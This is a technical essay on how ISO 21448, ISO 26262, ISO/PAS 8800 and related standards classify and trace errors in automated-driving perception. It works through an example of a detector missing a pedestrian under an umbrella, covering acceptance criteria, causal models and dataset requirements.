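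The false positive leads to hazardous behaviour, in this case braking on a clear road. The hazard is the potential for harm that the braking creates. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the standard's own examples, a collision from behind and vehicle occupants falling. Harm occurs only if the scenario contains conditions in which the hazard can hurt someone, such as a car following closely, and nobody gains control of the situation in time.

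In the umbrella case, the triggering condition is the combination of dusk, rain and a large umbrella over a pedestrian. The functional insufficiency is that the detector cannot recognise a person who looks like that, and the output insufficiency is a list of objects that omits the pedestrian. The hazardous behaviour is that the car does not brake, and the hazard is the potential collision. Harm follows if the car hits the pedestrian.

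In the highway example, a sign causes the error and a following car makes it dangerous, so an analyst can study how often each is present. In the umbrella example, the detector's weakness has no effect until a pedestrian with an umbrella appears, and that pedestrian is also the person in danger.

Whether a weakness in the camera's pedestrian detector leads to a collision also depends on the rest of the car. ISO 21448 calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if the car relies on the camera alone to start braking. If a radar can also start the braking, the car hits the pedestrian only when the radar misses the person too, and the weakness is a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

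Correcting the output alone is rarely enough. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), which applies the chain to neural networks in otherwise fault-free systems, warns that very different triggering conditions can cause the same output insufficiency. A detector might miss a pedestrian who is holding an umbrella at dusk or one who is crouching beside a parked car, and a remedy for one case may do nothing for the other.

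### Specification or performance

A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that does the same. ISO's examples include a sensor's range, the available computing power and the strength of the brakes or steering.

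ISO classifies its two road-sign examples differently. A system that can't handle an uncommon sign because nobody included it in the specification has an insufficiency of specification, while one that mistakes a sign for a vehicle has a performance insufficiency. With a learned detector, both errors could come from having too few pictures of such signs in the training data.

The umbrella detector presents the same difficulty. ISO counts derived requirements as part of the specification, even if a company stores them in a database under another name. A requirement on training data could be a derived requirement. If it omits umbrellas at dusk in the rain, the gap would then be an insufficiency of specification. This argument is stronger for learned components because their training examples partly replace a written specification.

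But an analyst can also start from the requirement that the detector find pedestrians. That requirement is complete, since it covers people under umbrellas. The gap is then a performance insufficiency, because the detector is not capable enough. ISO gives "misclassification by algorithm" as an example of a performance insufficiency, which favours this reading.

Classifying an error as a gap in the specification or a limit of performance affects where engineers look first. Someone who sees a gap in the specification will revise the data requirement, while someone who sees a limit of performance may add a sensor or lower the car's speed at dusk. The choice has much less effect on the manufacturer's duties, because ISO 21448 puts both kinds of insufficiency through the same process, so an analyst who can't decide between them can still continue.

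### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is classified as hazardous always depends on the particular system. A street with a pedestrian under an umbrella is hazardous for a car that fails to detect the pedestrian, but harmless if the car brakes.

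The umbrella scenario begins in area 3. The developers know about rain, dusk and umbrellas, but not that the combination defeats their detector. Once a test or an accident reveals this, the scenario moves to area 2. If the developers then improve the detector and show that the car brakes reliably, it moves to area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the first move to hazard identification and the second to hazard mitigation.

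Area 2 calls for an explicit evaluation of each known risk. Area 3 calls for statistical evidence, because its scenarios are unknown and can't be evaluated individually. Suitable methods include long-term tests with a fleet of cars and exploratory driving on public roads.

Diagrams of the four areas can mislead readers about risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Removing a thousand rare scenarios from area 3 could therefore improve safety less than finding one common fatal scenario. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the set of hazardous scenarios.

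### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

Analysts who follow ISO 21448 check only whether a behaviour's severity or controllability is zero, instead of assigning an ASIL. They leave exposure out of this step. They need not pursue a behaviour that can't injure anyone or that people can generally control. Putze and colleagues consider this check a step back from the finer ratings of ISO 26262 and find no reason for it in the standard.

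For every other hazardous behaviour, developers set an acceptance criterion, which defines when the level of risk is not unreasonable. The criterion may be a number, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, or a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing the disturbance from a lane-keeping system that steers when it shouldn't with that from a gust of side wind.

ISO lists several principles that can justify a criterion:

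- ALARP: the developers have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable.
- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good": the system is at least as safe as a comparable existing one.
- Positive risk balance: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- Minimal endogenous mortality: the system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate in the population.

The principles can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A detector that misses people under umbrellas may have a positive risk balance because it saves many other pedestrians, but it would still fail ALARP if a cheap radar could detect the people it misses.

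A validation target makes the criterion testable, for example by requiring no hazardous behaviour during a certain number of hours. In the standard's emergency braking example, which Betschinske and colleagues work through, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers calculate the human figure by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions.

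Suppose vehicles in one country travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million kilometres. For 95% confidence, the standard's formula then requires about 6 million kilometres of test driving without any unintended braking. If the car brakes once without cause, it fails the test, and driving further can't change that result.

Betschinske and colleagues call the comparison conservative because most unintended braking doesn't end in a collision. They add that it doesn't account for the rear-end collisions caused by human drivers that emergency braking can't prevent.

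Test distance alone is little evidence of how the system handles a pedestrian with an umbrella, because the test cars might drive all 6 million kilometres without meeting one. ISO therefore requires the tests to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies detectors that find cars with lidar (laser ranging), concludes that analysts must establish the conditions under which a detector meets its performance target.

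Putze and colleagues quote a further condition for acceptance, that no known scenario may lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A detector that regularly missed people in wheelchairs would therefore be unacceptable, even if the overall collision rate were low.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and Putze and colleagues report that German rules accept compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But they also find that its binding statements are few and abstract, and that it allows developers to evaluate every risk qualitatively. So two manufacturers could both comply while offering very different evidence about the same kind of detector.

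### The boundary with ISO 26262

ISO 21448 concedes in its introduction that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults." This sentence appears in the 2021 draft but not in the 2019 introduction. ISO's reason for treating the two separately is practical. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses only faults that make the system deviate from it, so functional insufficiencies need their own measures.

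*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) finds that ISO 26262 assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to illustrate this assumption. If the definition of the item doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road, analysts who follow ISO 26262 will find no malfunction related to potholes and add no protection against them.

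ISO divides the main causes of hazardous events as follows.

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Both |
| Other road users, weather, electromagnetic interference | Both, and others for interference |
| Attacks on the vehicle's security | ISO/SAE 21434 |
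| Direct effects of a technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam | Specific standards |

ISO added the entry for AI-based algorithms after the 2021 draft.

The pothole example fits ISO's reason better than the umbrella example does, because a car that isn't supposed to slow down for potholes has an unsafe intended functionality. In the umbrella example, the intended functionality is to brake for pedestrians, which is safe, and the danger arises because the car fails to carry it out. Werling and colleagues make this objection in a footnote, writing that the intended behaviour is "certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian".

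ISO 21448 partly resolves the question by defining intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal after accounting for the inherent limits of the components and technology. A known weakness of the detector can therefore be part of the intended behaviour, which supports the narrower reading of "design intent". Under the standard, the manufacturer must still analyse the umbrella miss and show that its risk is acceptable.

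Werling and colleagues also question whether dividing the work between two standards is worthwhile. Engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and where the standards overlap, there can be work that nobody feels responsible for. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

They accept that the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 works up to level 2. In a lane-keeping system, for example, even an attentive driver cannot control a sudden strong pull on the steering wheel. A simple limiter can prevent it, and engineers can develop the limiter to ASIL D under ISO 26262 without any complex perception. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so under ISO 21448 a rate of one drift per 1,000 hours might be acceptable. At level 3 the driver is no longer watching, so the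 perception system has to meet strict requirements on both faults and performance.

But Werling and colleagues concede that the measures for faults and for performance problems differ, and their main complaint about ISO 26262 supports ISO's case for treating the two separately. They say that the standard's approach of resolving every identified error doesn't suit perception. If a detector must find every pedestrian within 50 metres and place each one to within a metre, intensive testing will always turn up violations. They argue well for one vocabulary and one set of documents, but they don't show that engineers can treat a detector's remaining misses like coding mistakes. Their own framework estimates how often such misses occur.

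### Triggering conditions that nobody can name

Engineers can search for triggering conditions only if they have some idea of what to look for. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) notes that ISO 21448 offers a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors but no concrete method for finding new conditions. Koopman and Widen write that the standard assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before the cars go on the road.

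Neural networks make triggering conditions harder to find. A network may detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same person in the next, although the two images look alike to a human. Something in the second image triggered the miss, but it may be a pattern of pixels that nobody has a word for. The phrase ISO uses in its road-sign example, "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification", would identify such a pattern only by its effect.

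Adee and colleagues propose a way to find some unknown triggering conditions. They model the known conditions and their effects on perception in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. They then use statistical tests to pick out scenes that fit the model poorly. Experts examine those scenes, suggest what the triggering condition might be, add it to the model and test again. The method could well help them find a condition such as umbrellas at dusk, but they must still recognise and name what the scenes have in common.

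In principle, ISO 21448 answers the objection with area 3, because a statistical test counts hazardous behaviour whether or not anyone can explain it. Monitoring after release can also reveal conditions that the developers missed. However, Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the usual calculations lead to impractical amounts of test driving, particularly at higher levels of automation, and that none of the alternatives they examined can fully replace road tests. Errors caused by an unnamed condition are also hard to fix, because developers don't know which images to collect.

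### Errors that fall under both standards

ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, but some errors have causes that fall under both standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside a sensor. The crack is a hardware fault, while the moisture comes from the environment.

The umbrella miss could be another mixed case. Suppose wrong labels contributed to it and the camera also performs poorly at dusk. The wrong labels are a systematic fault, and the camera's weakness in low light is a performance insufficiency. Perhaps neither alone would have caused the miss.

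When a perception error has two root causes, it is better to assign each cause to its own standard. If incorrect labels and the camera both contribute, developers can correct the labels under ISO 26262 and assess the camera under ISO 21448. Classifying the whole error by root cause, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults* does, works badly in such cases. ISO says that engineers can draw on both standards when they work out the requirements. It called functional safety and SOTIF "distinct and complementary" in 2019 and 2021, but only "complementary" in 2022.

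The operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is specified to work, also has unclear limits. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) observes that no known method defines an ODD completely, so it may be hard to tell whether a car had a functional insufficiency or had left its ODD. If the umbrella car's manufacturer specified only dry weather, the miss happened outside the ODD. ISO 21448 can still apply, because ISO treats a driver's use of the system outside its ODD as misuse and, if reasonably foreseeable, as a potential triggering condition. Koopman and Widen argue that a car without a driver must enforce its ODD's limits itself and respond safely if conditions suddenly change.

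### The next edition

A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. Work began on 14 October 2025 under ISO's functional safety working group, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO lists the project as the replacement for the 2022 edition and moved it to the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The published scope still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, with the wording unchanged.

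## How ISO/PAS 8800 traces perception errors to their causes

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide perception errors by cause, so engineers have to know why a detector missed a pedestrian before they can tell which standard covers the miss. They often can't tell the cause from the error alone. A bit flipped by radiation in the umbrella detector's weights could have produced the same empty list of objects. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of cause in one process and uses the term "AI error", which engineers can apply before they know the cause.

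ISO published the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and focuses on machine learning. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance but doesn't need to interpret the traffic around the car.

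ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the field too fast-moving, for detailed requirements to ensure acceptable risk. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI elements create no unreasonable risk.

### Three causes of AI errors

An AI error can come from a random hardware fault, a classic systematic fault or a functional insufficiency. Developers handle both kinds of fault with ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies with methods extended from ISO 21448. For example, a trained model that can't recognise a person under a large umbrella has a functional insufficiency.

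*AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a set of slides on the standards then in preparation, already listed "classic systematic faults" as one of the causes. ISO 26262's definition of a systematic failure arguably fits any detector that misses the same image every time. By adding "classic", ISO seems to limit the term to mistakes in conventional design and programming, so the shortcomings of training would count as functional insufficiencies.

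ISO originally proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 deal with AI's "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour". The published introduction separates the two, assigning risks from malfunctioning behaviour to ISO 26262 and risks from functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448. This supports the view that the umbrella miss is an error but not a malfunction.

ISO 26262 also has to be adapted for neural networks. ISO's August 2024 draft adapts clauses from Part 4 (system development), Part 6 (software development) and Part 8 (supporting processes). An annex examines where Parts 4 and 6 leave gaps for machine learning.

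### Hazards come from other standards

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving. The vehicle-level team passes safety requirements to the AI developers, who look for errors that could violate those requirements.

This works only if the vehicle-level team recognises that the AI component matters for safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the team might not. A feature lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways, and an AI component checks whether the car is on one. If the component mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car offers the feature there, and if the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

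Under ISO 26262, the team rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which gives only QM. Under ISO 21448, the team still has to assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are above zero. A team that stopped at the QM rating might never apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm therefore want developers to assess every AI perception component under ISO 21448, whatever its ISO 26262 rating.

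Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for also assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates or other measurable targets for the AI component. In their view, the existing standards do not achieve this for level 3 systems, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill the gap.

### Burton's causal model

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root-cause classes and a way to classify errors by their impact on safety. Burton had published a causal model for machine learning in 2022 and proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 refer to such a model. According to AcademicJobs' *Simon Burton*, he led the specification's development and convenes the ISO working group responsible for it.

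Burton adapts the chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues. The chain starts with a cause in the training data or the model's architecture. For the umbrella detector, the developers may have collected too few images of umbrellas at dusk because they did not know the combination mattered. This leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, which generalises poorly to people whose heads and shoulders are hidden. When the car encounters such a person, the scene acts as a triggering condition and the model produces an erroneous output, a list that omits the pedestrian.

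Other software may still compensate for the error. It could compare the list with radar data, or check whether a pedestrian it has tracked for two seconds could really have vanished. If this post-processing does not compensate enough, the machine-learning system can take an unsafe action, such as reporting a clear road to the program that controls the brakes. Burton uses the term "safety-related failure" only when an error can lead to such an action.

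The model therefore separates a wrong output from a failure, and it defines failure without reference to a fault. In Burton's pedestrian example, the system must detect each pedestrian within a critical range often enough and accurately enough, in any sequence of N images, to avoid a collision. The developers choose N and the other limits. The system fails whenever it does not meet this condition, even if nobody finds a defect. Errors from faulty hardware or software in the computer that runs the machine-learning model follow a similar chain, which Burton leaves to functional safety standards.

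The table sets Burton's links beside the corresponding terms and duties in ISO/PAS 8800.

| Link | Burton | ISO/PAS 8800 | Umbrella case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Limits of the training data or architecture | Root cause, such as a dataset insufficiency | Too few images of umbrellas at dusk in the rain |
| Weakness | Insufficiency in the model | Functional insufficiency | Poor recognition of people under umbrellas |
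| Activation | Triggering condition | Triggering condition | A pedestrian with an umbrella crosses at dusk in the rain |
| Wrong output | Erroneous model output | AI error | No pedestrian in the list |
| Protection | Post-processing that fails to compensate | Measures to reduce the risk from AI errors | No radar check, or one that also misses the person |
| Effect | Unsafe action of the machine-learning system | Unsafe behaviour of the vehicle | The car does not brake |

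The three middle links, from weakness to wrong output, come from ISO 21448. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe that chain, a performance insufficiency can simply be a detection rate that is too low. Burton and ISO/PAS 8800 add the origin of the insufficiency, so an analyst also has to ask why the rate is too low.

Burton illustrates the analysis with a table for a pedestrian detector, from which these rows come.

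| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
| False negative | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Training on deliberately misleading images | Robustness certificates, which guarantee the output against small changes |
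| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification | Balanced training set | None |
| False positive | Lack of generalisation | Shift between training data and road conditions | None | Detection of unfamiliar images |

Underspecification can cause the system to miss a pedestrian or misclassify one, but only the missed pedestrian has a remedy while the vehicle is driving. Engineers therefore can't choose a measure from the cause alone. Underspecification also differs from the usual fault because the specification itself is missing, a problem Spanfelner and colleagues identified in 2012. Burton places it at the start of the causal chain without asking whether anyone made a mistake.

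### Searching the data for causes

ISO describes the safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 as focused on insufficiencies. Hawkins (2025) restates the main requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British Standards Institution. Developers must analyse the AI system's outputs, but must analyse its internal elements only "where reasonably practicable".

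Training data are easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires a separate safety analysis of the data. Developers define a life cycle for each dataset, from gathering the data to maintaining them. During this life cycle, they look for dataset insufficiencies, their root causes, and how they could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies, and link these requirements to the AI safety requirements.

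Suppose an AI safety requirement states how reliably the detector must find pedestrians within 50 metres. An analyst considers what could hide a person's outline, thinks of umbrellas, and finds that the dataset has only twelve pictures of them at dusk. The root cause is that the collection team drove mostly in summer. The analyst writes a dataset requirement for several hundred such pictures and links it to the detection requirement, and the team collects more data in November.

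Engineers can use established methods for this work. For AI models, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues list fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and HAZOP, in which a team applies guide words such as "less" or "other than" to each property of a system. The team could apply "less" to a dataset by asking what would happen if umbrellas appeared less often in the data than on real streets.

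*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers increasingly treat data as a safety-critical product equivalent to software code. Interviews with industry experts in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) give this comparison some support. The experts considered systematic mislabelling, vague labelling instructions and missing edge cases the most damaging problems. The first two resemble mistakes in conventional development, since somebody mislabels an image or writes a poor instruction, but an edge case may be missing even though nobody did anything wrong.

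### The stop-sign example

Hawkins, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a detector that finds road signs in camera images. Hawkins covers only errors caused by functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work deals with faults in the computer.

The vehicle-level team first decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins bases this allowance on an analysis in line with ISO 26262, although that standard sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures. An allowance for misses by a working detector is closer to an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448. Hawkins doesn't give the allowance a value, so the example assumes the kind of target that Werling and colleagues say is missing in practice.

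The team then converts the allowance into a probability of missing any one sign. If the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 200 of them in that distance, it may miss at most 0.5%. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so the team also considers the frame rate, the number of detections that the decision software needs, and the distance in which the car can stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

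- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector must not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The position matters because a car on a motorway could brake for a sign that applies only to the exit.

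The requirement on false detections depends heavily on the rest of the car. A detector that processes ten frames a second and reports a non-existent sign in just under 1% of them does so about every ten seconds. The car would be unusable if it stopped each time, so the decision software has to wait for several detections in a row. In Burton's terms, most of these false detections are erroneous outputs that never become failures.

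A detector can meet the 95% requirement and still overlook too many signs. At 50 km/h, a car takes almost six seconds to cover 80 metres, so at ten frames a second each sign appears in nearly 60 frames. If the detector misses 5% of the frames at random, it misses about three per sign, and the car still stops. But a detector that finds 95% of the signs in every frame and never detects the other 5% has the same score. It overlooks ten signs out of 200, ten times the assumed allowance. Burton's limit on successive misses would rule out such a detector.

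#### From requirements to data

Hawkins then restates the three requirements in terms developers can use in training. The detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. It must keep that score across a simplified list of conditions, namely rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden signs and damaged signs. Because a combined score can hide a weakness in one of its parts, the developers must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. They must also show how the overlap of two boxes in an image relates to 1.2 metres on the road.

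The dataset must meet five requirements. Its images must be representative of what the car's camera will see and must show only signs found on British roads. Each box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch covers part of it. The dataset must contain the same number of examples of each sign, and it must include examples of every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 kinds of sign, and remove the signs that do not occur in Britain. They have too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones made with generative AI. They also have too few images of warning signs for particular wild animals, so they merge those signs into a single class. The dataset then meets the requirement for equal numbers, although it has no more images of any of these signs than before.

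The requirement for combinations is very demanding. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 kinds of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. Some combinations are not viable, but the developers would still have very few images of most of the others.

#### Reporting what the detector cannot do

People who took no part in the development then test the chosen detector on separate data. Fog is especially difficult for the car's camera, so they add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. The detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

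Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers must tell the team responsible for the wider system if the detector does not fully meet its requirements or meets them only for some inputs. They document each known insufficiency and the inputs where it occurs, in this case images with haze above 0.5. That team can then add another source of information or change the requirements. Hawkins suggests that the team might allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

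The developers can make such a report without knowing the root cause. They may never find out whether the detector fails in dense fog because of its training images, its architecture or the lack of contrast in the picture, but the wider team can still limit where the car drives.

### Faults and gaps in the dataset

Unlike the older standards, ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't require an analyst who can't find a fault in the umbrella detector to decide whether the case belongs in the process. Wrong labels, missing images and an unsuitable architecture are all possible root causes of the same AI error, and developers have to deal with each of them.

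The specification also makes it harder for a manufacturer to lower its fault count by writing fewer data requirements. Developers must check whether gaps in a dataset could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement, and the dataset requirements must address those gaps. A manufacturer that never required pictures of umbrellas therefore can't defend their absence by saying that its dataset met every written requirement.

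However, analysts examining the dataset can still disagree about what counts as a fault. Hawkins's simplified list includes rain and fog but not snow. If the sign detector fails in falling snow, one analyst may say that the dataset met its requirement for combinations and that the developers have discovered a new insufficiency. Another may say that somebody made a mistake, because the images were not representative of what the camera sees and so violated a different requirement. Both can cite the same document, because "sufficiently representative" has no exact meaning.

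The analysts might also disagree about whether the dataset has an insufficiency. If the AI safety requirement is an average, such as detection in 95% of frames, the detector may satisfy it without recognising a single sign in snow, in which case the missing snow pictures cause no violation. They count as an insufficiency only if someone writes a requirement specific to snow, and that decision belongs partly to the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards.

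Tracing the cause can also fail for technical reasons. Burton warns that causal analysis is limited because neural networks are hard to explain, and that engineers will have to rely on judgement and statistical correlations to establish what caused an insufficiency. If the image itself is ambiguous, searching the dataset will not reveal a cause.

Tracing errors to their root causes thus shifts much of the classification problem to the dataset and some of it to the requirements. This is still useful, because a reviewer can count the pictures of umbrellas or read a labelling instruction, but can't find mistakes by inspecting the model's weights. Tracing works best for labelling errors and for gaps that somebody thought to look for, and worst for conditions that nobody anticipated.

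### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and UL 4600

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety in all industries, classifies the technology instead of the errors. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers assign a technology class based on how complex the problem is and how well existing safety standards transfer to it. Class I contains AI for which those standards are enough. Engineers also assign a usage level based on the task the AI performs.

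A team using this scheme decides, before any error occurs, whether the usual standards suffice for the whole detector. In ISO/PAS 8800, some of a detector's errors can fall under ISO 26262 and others under ISO 21448. ISO adapted several ideas from TR 5469 for road vehicles, including its redundancy architectures, but not its classes and usage levels.

TR 5469 is also broader. According to Simkin, it covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications with the same title, continues the work. Unlike a technical report, which only informs, a technical specification can set requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, on examples of application, entered the work programme in May 2024.

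UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is an argument supported by evidence that the entire vehicle, including its machine learning, is acceptably safe. Developers must consider equipment faults, design mistakes and limits of perception together, so the safety case must address the umbrella miss however an analyst classifies it. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an assurance argument, but only for the AI elements, and it gives more specific instructions for tracing an error to its cause.

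### Revisions under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It has since dropped a plan to replace the document with a two-part specification and is preparing a full International Standard, ISO 8800. ISO's project entries list 7 October 2026 as the registration date for both *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to every AI method, and later parts can add detail for machine learning.

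The 2024 scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately, but the scope of the new series refers only to unsafe behaviour "due to AI errors". If ISO keeps the new wording, an error will fall within the scope whatever its cause. A separate technical report is meant to show how to apply the current specification. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* dates that report from June 2026.

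The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Comments on the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the safety company UL forecast that the edition would be published in 2027, adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning, and include guidelines for handling training data. The training company Omnex now puts publication in the second quarter of 2028. Its *Automotive Standards Update* still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps the ISO 26262 committees need to address.

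If Part 6 of ISO 26262 included guidelines for collecting and labeling training images, a failure to follow them could count as a systematic fault, and fewer perception errors would fall under ISO 21448. Omnex doesn't expect a draft International Standard for the next edition of ISO 21448 until the end of 2028, so for some time manufacturers may have to combine a new edition of ISO 26262 with the 2022 edition of ISO 21448.

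## Hazard analysis methods applied to perception errors

ISO/PAS 8800 takes its vehicle-level hazards from other standards and has developers look inside the AI system for what causes errors. Engineers mostly identify hazards and find the causes of errors with methods that are older than learned perception. An analyst can record the umbrella miss with any of the main methods, but they differ in how far back they trace it. Some also rely on ratings that engineers devised for parts that break or wear out.

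### HARA

A HARA begins with what the vehicle might do wrong. Molloy and McDermid use three prompts at the vehicle level: a function may be absent when needed (omission), present when not needed (commission), or wrong in some other way. For emergency braking, omission gives "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". An analyst can list this hazard without knowing whether a cable came loose, a bit flipped in memory or the detector missed someone under an umbrella. ISO 26262 restricts hazards to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but this has little effect on which hazards are listed because the analyst has not yet looked for causes.

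The rating suits perception errors less well. The umbrella event was rated ASIL C with an attentive driver and ASIL D without one. An ASIL determines how rigorously developers must work, but it doesn't limit how often a working detector may miss people. Suppose two teams apply every technique that ISO 26262 recommends for ASIL D, and their detectors reach recalls of 99% and 99.9%. The first detector misses ten times as many pedestrians as the second, yet both teams have met the ASIL's requirements, so someone has to specify the required recall separately.

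Analysts can also underrate exposure by including the triggering condition in the description of the situation. They would give "a pedestrian crosses a city street" the highest class, E4. For "a pedestrian under a large umbrella crosses at dusk in the rain", E2 looks reasonable, and with S3 and C2 the rating drops from ASIL C to ASIL A. If they did the same for people carrying large parcels and people in long capes, every entry could get a low rating, even though one detector has to recognise all of them. It is better to leave the triggering condition out, because exposure should reflect how often a missing brake command could hurt someone, and the umbrella helps to explain why the command is missing.

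#### Starting from the limitations of neural networks

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from known weaknesses and work towards hazards. They treat the camera perception module of a car at level 3 or above as the item and consider five limitations:

- poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes
- inefficiency, which can delay the output
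- lack of explainability
- implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air
- lack of robustness to small or malicious changes in the image

The umbrella miss belongs under poor generalisation. The corresponding hazard is that the module fails to detect objects in unseen conditions and the car collides with them. The severity is fatal injury. The safety goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". Developers would struggle to prove they had met this goal, because it has no error rate and no limit on the scenarios.

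Pavlitska and colleagues then apply the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, to the same limitations. This analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. An attacker might put an unfamiliar object in front of the car, or put a sticker on a vehicle so that the network detects an empty road. Both threats have high impact and medium feasibility, so the risk is high. Implausible outputs matter more for security than for safety because an attacker could provoke them.

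By this reasoning, someone who prints a pattern on an umbrella to hide from the detector creates a security threat, while an ordinary umbrella that happens to hide its owner activates a functional insufficiency. Both cases may involve the same weakness in the network and have the same remedy.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the risk levels on their own judgement. Some of the five limitations also don't suit a HARA. For example, they list the inability to debug a model as a hazard, but describe lack of explainability as "not directly hazardous". Being unable to debug a model makes other errors harder to find, but doesn't itself make the car do anything.

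#### Perception components rated QM

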